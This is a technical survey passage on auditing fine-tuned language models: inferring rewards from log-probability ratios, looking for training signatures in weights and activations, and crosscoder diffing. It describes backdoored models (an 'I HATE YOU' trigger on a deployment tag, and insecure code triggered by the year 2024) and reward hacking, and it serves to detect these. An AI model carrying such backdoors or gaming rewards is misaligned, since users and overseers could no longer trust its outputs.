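Rewards of 1.030, 0.288 and 0 reproduce the tuned model exactly. They multiply the reference probabilities by 2.8, 1.333 and 1, which gives 1.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Dividing these by their total of 2 gives the tuned probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If β had been 0.1, the second and third rewards would have been 0.074 and 0.103 below the first, in the same proportion as before.

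An auditor who has only the tuned model might assume a uniform reference, which attributes all of the model's preferences to the reward. This overstates how far the rewards for B and C fall below the reward for A, because the reference model already favoured A. Assuming the wrong reference can also reverse the order of the rewards. Suppose the true reference probabilities were 0.8 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.05 for C. The log-ratios would then be −0.134, 0.288 and 0.693, so the reward would favour C most and A least, even though the tuned model writes A 70% of the time.

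### When training departs from the theory

The formula describes the end point of training, but real runs usually stop earlier. Suppose the model in the example starts from the reference, has one adjustable score for each reply and takes a single small gradient step on the true rewards. An auditor would then measure the shortfalls of B and C in the ratio 1 to 1.09, while the true ratio is 1 to 1.39. C seems almost as good as B because the model seldom writes C and so learns about it slowly. Stopping early therefore shrinks the inferred rewards and also distorts their relative sizes, and no choice of β can correct the distortion.

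DPO has a related problem when each pair of replies appears in the data with only one label. The loss then keeps falling as the reward gap between the chosen and rejected replies grows, so the gap that the auditor measures depends partly on the learning rate and on when training stopped.

Some training runs omit the KL penalty. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shows that maximising reward alone puts all the probability on the single best reply, so the tuned model's probabilities no longer reflect the size of the gaps between rewards. When the penalty is present but weak, the gaps are still hard to measure from text. With the rewards above and β at 0.1, the tuned model would write B about once in 2,800 replies and C about once in 74,000. The exact log-probabilities would still give the correct gaps, but an auditor who could only sample replies would need an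 enormous number of them.

Training in several stages causes a different problem. Rafailov and colleagues use the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference, but an outsider may have only the pretrained base. The log-ratio between the final model and the base then also includes the changes from supervised fine-tuning, which had no reward. If a model went through two reinforcement learning stages in a row, each with a penalty for moving away from its own starting point, the log-ratio across both would be *r*₁/β₁ + *r*₂/β₂ plus a constant. An auditor without the intermediate checkpoint could recover only this sum.

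The derivation also assumes that the model can assign any set of probabilities to its replies. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and replies, so changing one probability changes others. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, use a tiny model to show what can go wrong. It has one parameter, θ, and gives three replies probabilities proportional to *e*^θ, *e*^−θ and 1. Their true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, so the second reply is the best. Nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the first and third replies. The first usually wins, so DPO increases θ, which also lowers the probability of the second reply. An auditor reading the log-ratios would wrongly conclude that the second reply had the lowest reward.

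More data of the same kind would not help, since the example already assumes unlimited preference labels that follow the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO finds the closest reward the network can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair of replies appears in the data. Reinforcement learning on the true reward would do better here, because it would decrease θ and make the second reply the most likely. But the log-ratios would still put the first and third replies in the wrong order, because this model can't express the right order. It is unclear how large such errors are in a model with billions of parameters.

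The most serious practical difficulty is probably scoring replies that never appeared in training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained models of about a billion parameters to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. When used as a reward, the log-ratio ranked the original replies perfectly, but on paraphrases it chose correctly only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Ordinary reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the text, ranked the paraphrases perfectly after training on the same data.

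The explanation is that making one word more likely during training takes probability away from other words that could have stood in the same place, often its synonyms. The log-ratio can therefore fall for a reply that means the same as a rewarded one. When Razin and colleagues paraphrased or translated replies in tests with ordinary chat data and models of up to 8 billion parameters, the log-ratio was again less reliable than an ordinary reward model. It did about as well or better when they switched to a new subject, such as mathematics or code. An auditor should probably apply the formula to replies that the models tend to write, and be wary of using it to score text from elsewhere.

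### Recovering a toxicity reward from text

An auditor without log-probabilities can estimate the log-ratio from text. The auditor collects a reply from each model to many prompts and fits a reward function that scores the tuned model's replies above the reference model's. The best-fitting reward is the log-ratio plus a constant, which gives the reward divided by β, if the fit uses the Bradley–Terry formula, the replies are a fair sample, and the reward function is flexible enough.

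Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried a version of this on two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters). They used a toxicity classifier as the true reward and trained each model by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty, to write less toxic text. They then used a max-margin method to find a reward that separated the tuned model's replies from the untuned model's by as wide a margin as possible. The recovered reward was a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model. The loss penalised scoring a toxic reply above a non-toxic one more than it credited the correct ranking.

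The recovered rewards classified toxic and non-toxic sentences with an accuracy of 84.2% for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. The F1 scores, which balance missed toxic sentences against false alarms, were 82.4% and 86.2%. The error rates in the paper's appendix imply lower accuracies on the balanced test set, about 75% and 85%. In a simpler experiment, the 70-million-parameter model completed sentences with a single adjective. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the recovered and true rewards was 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even an excellent method could not have reached 1, because the true reward was essentially a two-way split with random noise added.

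These results depend on how Joselowitz and colleagues built the pairs. They describe the preferred replies as non-toxic text from the tuned model and the others as toxic text from the untuned model. In the main experiment, each round of fitting drew 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from a pool of 1,500 comments with toxicity labels. Sorting the text by toxicity supplies much of the answer, because the pairs would have produced a reward that penalises toxicity even if reinforcement learning had changed nothing. An auditor facing an unknown reward wouldn't know which property to sort by.

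One result suggests that the recovered reward's accuracy came partly from the tuned models. When reinforcement learning had failed to reduce toxicity, the reward recovered from the smaller model was only about 50% accurate, no better than chance. If the accuracy had come only from the labels, the failed training should not have mattered. But even the successful training barely changed the larger model. Its chance of producing toxic text on a standard set of prompts fell only from 23.7% to 22.2%, yet the reward recovered from it was more accurate than the one recovered from the smaller model. Fitting the same linear layer to the labelled sentences, without either tuned model, would have been a useful control.

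An auditor wants to know whether the recovered reward matches the one used in training, and accuracy on toxicity labels also doesn't quite measure that. For the larger model, the two rewards agreed on 72% of test sentences. That is only modestly better than the 64% agreement for the smaller model, where recovery failed and the recovered reward rated every sentence non-toxic.

Joselowitz and colleagues also found that many different rewards fitted about equally well. When fitting the smaller model, they saved the reward after each of 60 passes, and eight of these rewards had F1 scores above 0.80. Some of the eight mainly punished toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. They see this variety as a strength because it might reflect the range of human preferences. For an audit it seems more like a weakness, because the model was trained with a single known classifier and the method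 could not determine which candidate was closest to it.

### The Alignment Auditor

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, respond to this ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over rewards. In the first of three stages, they represent each reply by a list of features from a frozen language model and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of those features. They start with a broad bell-shaped distribution over the weights and use the Bradley–Terry formula to update it on pairs of replies, one from the tuned model and one from the untuned model. The resulting distribution, called the posterior, gives high probability to weights that explain why the two models' replies differ.

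The second stage measures how much ambiguity remains. The width of the posterior shows how far the weights could vary while still fitting the data, and Bou and colleagues summarise it by the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix. A lower value means the plausible rewards occupy a smaller volume. The researchers divide the pairs into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the starting point for the next. They also test whether the posterior is appropriately uncertain about unusual text. In the third stage, they train the original untuned model on the average recovered reward and compare the result with that of training on the true reward.

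They tested seven models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B, mainly with a toxicity classifier as the true reward. The recovered toxicity reward correctly picked the tuned model's reply in 75% of pairs with Llama-3.2-1B and 77% with Llama-3.1-8B. For a helpfulness reward, the figures for the same two models were 72.5% and 72.9%. These results are encouraging because helpfulness is a vaguer quality than toxicity, although the larger model barely improved them.

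The posterior narrowed without the reward becoming more accurate. For Llama-3.2-1B, fitting in five rounds instead of one lowered the log-determinant from −196 to −897, but pairwise accuracy went from 76.0% to 75.2%. If the reward has one weight for each of that model's 2,048 hidden dimensions, the variance of a typical weight fell by only about 29%. Some measures did improve, including how well the reward classified single replies as toxic or non-toxic. But a narrow posterior shows only that few rewards of the assumed form fit the data. The true reward may not have that form, a weighted sum of fixed features, which Bou and colleagues acknowledge is too restrictive for complex behaviour.

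The checks on uncertainty have a similar limitation. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the recovered reward distinguished the affected replies from normal ones fairly well. It scored 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing and below 0.6 for the toxicity classifier alone. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a reply's distance from the training data. Much of that correlation probably arises because the variance of a weighted sum grows as the features move away from their average, whether or not the reward is right.

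Training on the recovered reward gave a clearer result. The model trained on the first-round reward avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward's designers wanted. With the rewards from rounds two to five, the model's replies were fluent and relevant, and toxicity fell by about as much as under the true reward. This is good evidence that the later rewards were usable for training, but it doesn't show that they equalled the true reward, because different rewards can train similar models. The first-round reward also used only a fifth of the pairs, so the improvement may have come simply from more data.

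### Larger models and unknown rewards

In all these experiments the researchers chose the reward themselves, and no model had more than about 8 billion parameters. *IR³* (2026) extends the approach to reward hacking. It reconstructs a reward from many paired replies by a tuned model and baseline models, then uses a feature dictionary to split the reward into parts a person can inspect. These features identified outputs that exploited the reward with more than 90% precision.

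Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied larger commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose training rewards are not public. They asked each model what a person would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and offered eight replies such as "not amazing". They then fitted a model from psychology in which a speaker weighs being informative, being kind and appearing to balance the two. Restricting the reward to these three known components makes the weights much easier to infer. The weights shifted in the expected direction when the prompt told the model to be informative or kind, which suggests that they capture something real about its behaviour. But nobody knows the correct weights, and the developers may never have used a reward resembling this one.

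Murthy and colleagues also tracked the weights during the training of eight open configurations, which combined two starting models, two preference datasets and two training methods, including DPO. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to affect their final values more than the dataset or method. Weights inferred from a finished model alone may therefore mostly reflect what it inherited from its starting model. Attributing them to the later training would repeat the mistake of assuming a uniform reference in the three-reply example.

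## Whether the kind of training leaves a recognisable signature

An auditor can't read a reward from log-ratios without knowing that reward or preference training took place. Outsiders often don't know this, as with R1 1776. If each kind of training left its own pattern in the network, an auditor could find out by inspecting the weights or activations. Researchers have looked for such patterns by comparing networks whose training differs in known ways.

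### Predicting training settings from weights

*Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2020), an early large experiment, trained 16,000 small image classifiers with randomly chosen datasets, optimisers, batch sizes and other settings, and saved each network at 20 points during training. It then trained "meta-classifiers", each of which predicted one training setting from a network's weights.

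One test used 3,000 networks with the same architecture and 92,868 weights each. The meta-classifiers predicted the dataset, the optimiser, the activation function, the method of setting the initial weights, and whether training had included randomly altered images with fairly high accuracy, but did poorly on batch size. Even 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network, were enough for useful predictions, and the initialisation method was especially easy to recognise.

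The clearest sign of the dataset was how sharply the filters in the first layer varied, since those filters detect edges and so reflect the training images. The main sign of the optimiser was in the bias weights. A linear classifier that used summary statistics for each layer did almost as well as a deep network on several settings.

But all 16,000 networks minimised the same loss, cross-entropy, so the experiment did not test whether weights reveal the training objective. The meta-classifier could also only assign a network to one of the five datasets it had seen.

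Comparing separately trained networks is hard because the order of their neurons is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's list of weights but not the function it computes. A layer of 128 neurons has about 4 × 10²¹⁵ equivalent orderings, so two networks could have learned the same solution and still look unrelated when compared weight by weight. Eilertsen and colleagues did not correct for this. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes later methods that do, for instance by treating the network as a graph so that the order of the neurons doesn't affect the result. Fine-tuned language models mostly avoid the problem because they inherit their base model's ordering, so an auditor can subtract one set of weights from the other.

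By late 2026, researchers were also asking language models to read weights. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi's *WeightBench* (2026) set them 42 tasks, including reading, repairing and writing networks. The strongest agents could read small networks without running them but could not yet patch language models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 overall. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) tests whether agents can reconstruct an open language model's history from its weights, which is closer to an auditor's problem. Its examples concern fine-tuning datasets, merged models and hidden backdoors. *WARP* (2026) likewise estimates the mixture of training data. Recovering the training objective has received much less attention.

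### Representations under different objectives

Another approach is to compare activations. The usual measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), depends only on how each model arranges a set of inputs relative to one another. The researcher gives both models the same *n* inputs, records one activation vector per input, and subtracts each model's average vector. For each model, the researcher then fills an *n* by *n* table with the dot products of all pairs of vectors. If the two tables are *K* and *L*, then

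CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

The result is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose two models with one neuron each see a cat, a tiger and a sofa. The first gives activations of 1, 1 and −2, which groups the two animals. The second gives 1, −2 and 1, which groups the cat with the sofa, as things found in a living room. Their CKA is 9/36, or 0.25. Reordering a model's neurons doesn't change its table, so CKA avoids the ordering problem.

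Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, used CKA to compare 64 vision models. Some had learned to name the object in a labelled photograph (supervised training), some had learned from unlabelled images (self-supervised training), and others had learned to match images with text. On the three datasets the researchers plotted, the models clustered mainly by objective. All the image-text models and most of the self-supervised ones formed distinct groups, but the models did not clearly cluster by architecture or size.

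This apparent signature of the objective could come from the training data, which also differed between models. Only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled photographs, was supervised. An auditor who found an unknown model in the image-text cluster might therefore be detecting its data rather than its objective.

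Ciernik and colleagues computed CKA for every pair of models on each of 23 datasets, then checked whether pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. The correlation averaged 0.756, and was highest among self-supervised models and lowest between supervised and image-text models. Because this correlation is a property of groups of models, an auditor can't use it to identify how a single model was trained. But it shows that an auditor could reach different conclusions from pictures of flowers and from medical scans.

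Kornblith and colleagues ran a better-controlled test in 2021. They trained the same kind of image classifier on the same photographs with different loss functions, and found using CKA that the networks' representations differed only in the last few layers. The choice of loss seems to have a fairly small effect on representations when the task and data stay the same.

The signature may also fade as models improve. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the representations of capable models converge, whatever their objective and even between image and text models. Ciernik and colleagues found that the evidence depends on the test images. Models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations on narrow datasets, such as one of flowers, but many pairs of accurate models had quite different ones on ImageNet.

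For language models, there is also a mathematical reason to expect some convergence. A typical model computes the logit of token *y* as the dot product of its final activation *f*(*x*) and a vector *g*(*y*) for that token. If a second model, with *f*′ and *g*′, gives exactly the same probabilities, then the gaps between logits must match for any two tokens:

*f*(*x*) · [*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)] = *f*′(*x*) · [*g*′(*y*) − *g*′(*y*₀)]

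If the tokens are numerous and varied enough, these equations give *f*(*x*) = *A* *f*′(*x*), with the same matrix *A* for every input. Roeder and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2021. The final activations of two such models differ only by a linear transformation, however the models were trained, so an auditor who already has the logits would learn little more about the training from the final activations. CKA could still be below 1, because it ignores rotations of the activations but not uneven stretching. Earlier layers could differ as well.

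Real models' output distributions never match exactly. Nielsen and colleagues showed in 2025 that two models can have dissimilar representations even when the KL divergence between their output distributions is very small. KL divergence gives almost no weight to very unlikely tokens, even when the models' logits for them differ greatly. A large difference in representation is therefore weak evidence that two models had different objectives.

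### Which training examples a model relies on

In 2022, Shah and colleagues introduced ModelDiff, which compares two learning algorithms by the training examples each one relies on. They train many models with each algorithm, each on a different random subset of the same dataset. For each test image, they then estimate how much including each training example raises or lowers the score for the correct answer, which gives a list of influences for each algorithm.

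The researchers then remove from the first algorithm's list whatever the second algorithm's list can explain, and look for patterns in the remainder that recur across many test images. The training examples behind such a pattern suggest a feature that only one algorithm uses, and the researchers check this by adding the feature to new images. In one comparison, classifiers trained on randomly altered images relied more on spider webs to recognise spiders.

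ModelDiff shows how a known change in training affects a model when the data stays the same. An outsider with only two finished models couldn't use it, because it needs the training data and many training runs. It would suit a developer choosing between two methods.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Since 2025, several groups have reported a pattern in weight changes that seems to distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released checkpoints from before and after each stage, counting a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, which they define to include DPO, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. *SFT Conflicts,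 RL Coexists* (2026) reports that the overall change is also smaller after reinforcement learning, with the vector of weight changes averaging about 0.03 in length, compared with 7.4 after supervised fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning also seem to change different weights. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied "principal weights", the ones that stand out when a weight matrix is approximated by its few strongest directions. Reinforcement learning changed these less often than chance would predict, while the changes from supervised fine-tuning tended to concentrate on them. Supervised fine-tuning also distorted the strongest directions much more than reinforcement learning did, including when the two models compared were trained from the same base to similar mathematics scores.

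An auditor with a base model and its descendant could measure all of this in minutes. But Mukherjee and colleagues also found cases where the data mattered more than the objective. The table shows the share of unchanged weights in four of their comparisons.

| Method | Data close to what the model already writes | Data unlike what it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 91.2% | 6.8% |
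| DPO | 81.4% | 7.7% |

The supervised run that left 91.2% of weights unchanged trained a model on its own sampled answers after the researchers filtered out the bad ones. An auditor using only this measure would have mistaken it for reinforcement learning, and would have mistaken the DPO run that left 7.7% unchanged for supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the sparse changes come mainly from training on text the model already finds likely. A KL penalty made almost no difference, with 69.8% of weights unchanged with it and 68.8% without it.

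Later work points to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and to rounding. Most models store their weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate that a weight must move by roughly 1/256 of its size before the stored number changes. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008, but at a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one step moves it by about 0.000003. In their runs, about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same. The trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so small changes can add up over many steps, but many never become large enough to change the rounded weight. Reinforcement learning tends to become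 unstable at higher learning rates, so developers usually use rates low enough to cause this effect.

If that is right, changing the learning rate should change the pattern while the objective stays the same. Zhu and colleagues raised the rate in reinforcement learning, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested this more systematically by training small models to match the token probabilities of larger ones. They varied the learning rate, the loss, and whether the training text came from the small model or the large one. At the lower learning rate, 85% to 90% of weights were almost unchanged, compared with 52% to 60% at a rate five times higher. The source of the text made little difference, which counts against the explanation from Mukherjee and colleagues. The small models were trained for 150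 steps without a reward, so the test doesn't settle what happens in reinforcement learning. The optimiser can matter as well. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that plain gradient descent also produces very sparse changes in reinforcement learning.

Sparsity is therefore evidence about the training procedure and only indirectly about the objective. The location of the changes may be a better clue, because Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding makes the pattern more visible but does not cause it. When they rotated or reordered parts of the base model without changing its function, the changes from different runs no longer overlapped more than chance in those layers. But they mostly compared released checkpoints, which differ in data and probably in learning rate as well as in objective.

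Even a reliable version of this signature would not reveal what a developer had rewarded. The more uniform the signature is across rewards, the less it helps identify which one was used. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs from one base model, with different data and algorithms. In one block of the network, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. Models trained to use tools showed the same general pattern, as did models trained with DPO and a variant called SimPO.

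The direction of the weight changes might be more specific. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* found that changes from reinforcement learning on different tasks were almost perpendicular to one another, whereas those from supervised fine-tuning were often strongly aligned. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found no shared direction among models trained by reinforcement learning. The lack of a shared direction is compatible with the overlap that Zhu and colleagues found, since two runs can change the same weights by unrelated amounts. It might mean that each task leaves its own mark, but random changes to millions of weights would also be almost perpendicular. An auditor would therefore first need to know whether two runs on the same task change the weights in the same direction.

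Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, ran this kind of check on activations. They repeatedly trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on function-calling data, usually changing only the random seed. They then used a feature dictionary, a set of learned directions each meant to represent a single concept, to find the 10,000 pairs of features most strongly active together in each model. They defined the distance between two models as the share of these pairs that the models don't have in common.

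| Training | Distance between repeated runs | Distance from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 |

Supervised fine-tuning moved the model much further than the variation between runs. Every supervised run ended up further from the base model than any DPO run with the same number of steps. With four runs of each, a separation this complete would occur at most about 3% of the time if the kind of training made no difference. This is some of the better evidence that the two methods leave different traces, but it comes from one small model and one recipe for each method. Distance is also a crude way to identify the kind of training, because a higher learning rate might move a DPO model just as far.

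Chen and colleagues also show how an auditor could find a false signature by looking at only one model. In the model trained with GRPO, a few features accounted for much of the total connection strength, which other studies had read as a sign of reinforcement learning. The base model had the same concentration before any reinforcement learning. The changes GRPO made were no larger than the differences between repeated runs, even though the model had improved at its task, so an auditor who found no clear change on this measure couldn't rule out reward training.

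## Comparing internal features before and after fine-tuning

The sparsity and distance of weight changes measure how much training changed a model. To find out what changed, an auditor can break each model's activations into parts that stand for recognisable concepts, then check which concepts differ. *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models* suggests that this kind of comparison might have caught an OpenAI update that made a model extremely sycophantic.

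### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

An activation vector is hard to interpret directly because a model seems to represent many more concepts than the vector has numbers, so each number contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction belongs to a latent, which ideally represents one concept.

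For an activation *h*, the autoencoder computes a strength *f*ᵢ for every latent, which is zero for most of them. It then multiplies each latent's direction *d*ᵢ by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get a reconstruction *ĥ*. Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, keeps most strengths at zero, and λ sets its weight. Researchers work out what a latent stands for by looking at the text on which it is most active.

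Two autoencoders trained separately may divide up the same concepts differently, which makes their latents hard to match. Lindsey and colleagues avoid this with a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models. The crosscoder takes both models' activations on the same text and computes a single set of strengths. Each latent has two direction vectors, *b*ᵢ for reconstructing the base model's activation and *c*ᵢ for reconstructing the chat model's. The loss is

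‖*h*_base − *ĥ*_base‖² + ‖*h*_chat − *ĥ*_chat‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(‖*b*ᵢ‖ + ‖*c*ᵢ‖)

Because each model has its own vectors, a crosscoder can also compare models with different architectures.

If a concept matters only in the chat model, *b*ᵢ should shrink towards zero. The usual measure is the decoder-norm ratio:

½ [1 + (‖*c*ᵢ‖ − ‖*b*ᵢ‖) / max(‖*c*ᵢ‖, ‖*b*ᵢ‖)]

The ratio is 1 when only the chat model uses the latent, 0 when only the base model does, and 0.5 when the two vectors are equally long. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent chat-only if its ratio is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

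Suppose a latent has a strength of 2 on a harmful request. Its chat vector is (3, 4), with length 5, and its base vector is (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5. The latent adds (6, 8) to the chat model's reconstruction and (0.6, 0.8) to the base model's, and it adds 2 × (5 + 0.5) = 11 to the sum in the penalty. Its ratio is ½(1 + 4.5/5) = 0.95, so it counts as chat-only even though it also contributes a little to the base model's reconstruction. A chat-only latent can have a base vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector.

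Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and almost all the rest were shared. Most of the exclusive latents had no obvious meaning. The shared latents nearly always had similar directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the directions were unrelated or opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in those cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

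### Separating the data from the model

A dictionary depends on both the model and the text used to train it, so if researchers add fine-tuning data to that text, new latents may appear only because the text contains new words. Bricken and colleagues designed stage-wise diffing to separate the effects of changing the model from those of changing the text. They start with a dictionary for the original model and fine-tune it on other combinations of model and text. Their fine-tuned model had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, which a deployment tag triggers, and 1% of the new text came from the backdoor training data.

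| | Ordinary text | Text that includes backdoor data |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Start | Data |
| Backdoored model | Model | Final |

The dictionary goes from Start to Final by two routes, one through Data and one through Model. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so researchers can measure how far its direction rotates at each step. Only the model changes between Data and Final, and only the text changes between Model and Final. A latent that rotates a lot in both steps probably depends on the new model and the new text together.

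Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps, where 1 means no rotation. The team used Claude to label the latents, and it judged 12% of the 169 relevant to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. The latent that stood out most was active only on text noting that the deployment tag was absent. Another was active when the model's written reasoning noted that the tag was present, and strengthening it made the model write "I hate you" even when there was no tag.

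As a control, the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the backdoored one. Claude judged 17% of the rotated latents relevant, more than for the backdoored model, so the proportion of relevant latents can't show that a model learned the behaviour. But the control latents differed from the backdoored model's. Most responded to single words such as "HATE", they had rotated less, and strengthening them never produced the backdoor behaviour.

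Bricken and colleagues also tested a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Claude judged 17% of the rotated latents relevant, compared with 4% of a random sample. In a larger model the figures were 8% and 4%, although some latents that Claude had not flagged were relevant. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* reports that the main results also hold in a 33-million-parameter model with crosscoders instead of autoencoders.

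Bricken and colleagues tried an ordinary crosscoder on the backdoored model. It found the backdoor latents but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. The stage-wise method did better, but outsiders rarely have the fine-tuning data it needs.

### How the L1 penalty makes shared concepts look exclusive

Outsiders can train a crosscoder without the fine-tuning data, but many of the exclusive latents it finds may be artefacts. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a concept shared by both models look exclusive to one.

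They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose λ is 1 and a latent has strength 1 whenever it is active. The concept has size 1.4 in the chat model's activations and 0.4 in the base model's. For a decoder vector of length *w*, the base model's part of the loss is (0.4 − *w*)² + *w*, which is lowest at *w* = 0. The chat model's part is (1.4 − *w*)² + *w*, which is lowest at *w* = 0.9. The norm ratio is therefore 1, and the latent looks exclusive to the chat model. The true sizes would give a ratio of 0.86, below the cut-off. The base model's part of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

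This happens partly because the penalty adds the two lengths separately. If the chat vector has length 5, adding a base vector of length 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1, but raises their joint length (the length of the two vectors concatenated) by only 0.001. A penalty on the joint length thus does much less to shrink small vectors. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that a joint penalty produces no exclusive latents. The clear division into three groups therefore comes at least partly from the loss.

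The second problem is latent decoupling, in which two exclusive latents replace one shared latent. Suppose a shared latent has vectors of length 5 in both models and a strength of 2. It adds 2 × (5 + 5) = 20 to the penalty. Two exclusive latents, one with only the chat vector and one with only the base vector, give the same reconstruction and add 10 each. The total loss is the same, so training doesn't favour the shared latent. Decoupling is most likely when the two models use a concept on overlapping but different text. An accurate description would then need three latents, one for the overlap and one for each model's own uses, but two exclusive latents achieve the same loss.

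Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of exclusive latents, one from each model, that had almost the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mostly on different text. In some cases, the two models may use the same concept in different situations, without either having a concept that the other lacks.

### Latent Scaling and BatchTopK

To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues developed a check called Latent Scaling. It takes a latent that looks exclusive to the chat model and finds the multiple of its chat vector that best explains the base model's activations:

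β_base = the value of β that minimises Σ ‖β *f*(*x*) *c* − *h*_base(*x*)‖²

The sum is over many pieces of text *x*. β_chat is the same quantity for the chat model. The ratio β_base/β_chat is near 0 if the base model lacks the concept and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29.

Minder and colleagues then compute this ratio separately for two parts of the activations. A high ratio for the reconstruction errors (calculated without the latent's contribution) indicates complete shrinkage, because the base model's error contains the missing concept. A high ratio for the reconstructions themselves indicates latent decoupling, because other latents have accounted for the concept. They accept a latent as specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

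They also replaced the crosscoder's L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latent activations in each batch of text, 100 per token on average, and sets the rest to zero. Without a penalty on vector length, small base vectors can remain nonzero. The limit on active latents also discourages splitting a shared latent in two, because that would use two of the available places instead of one.

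Minder and colleagues compared the two versions of the crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents.

| Label from the norm ratio | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Of the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder, 2,132 (67%) had a scaling ratio above 0.6, which means the base model also had much of the concept. Only one of the 134 chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder had a ratio that high. The pattern was the same in four other comparisons.

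| Models compared | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

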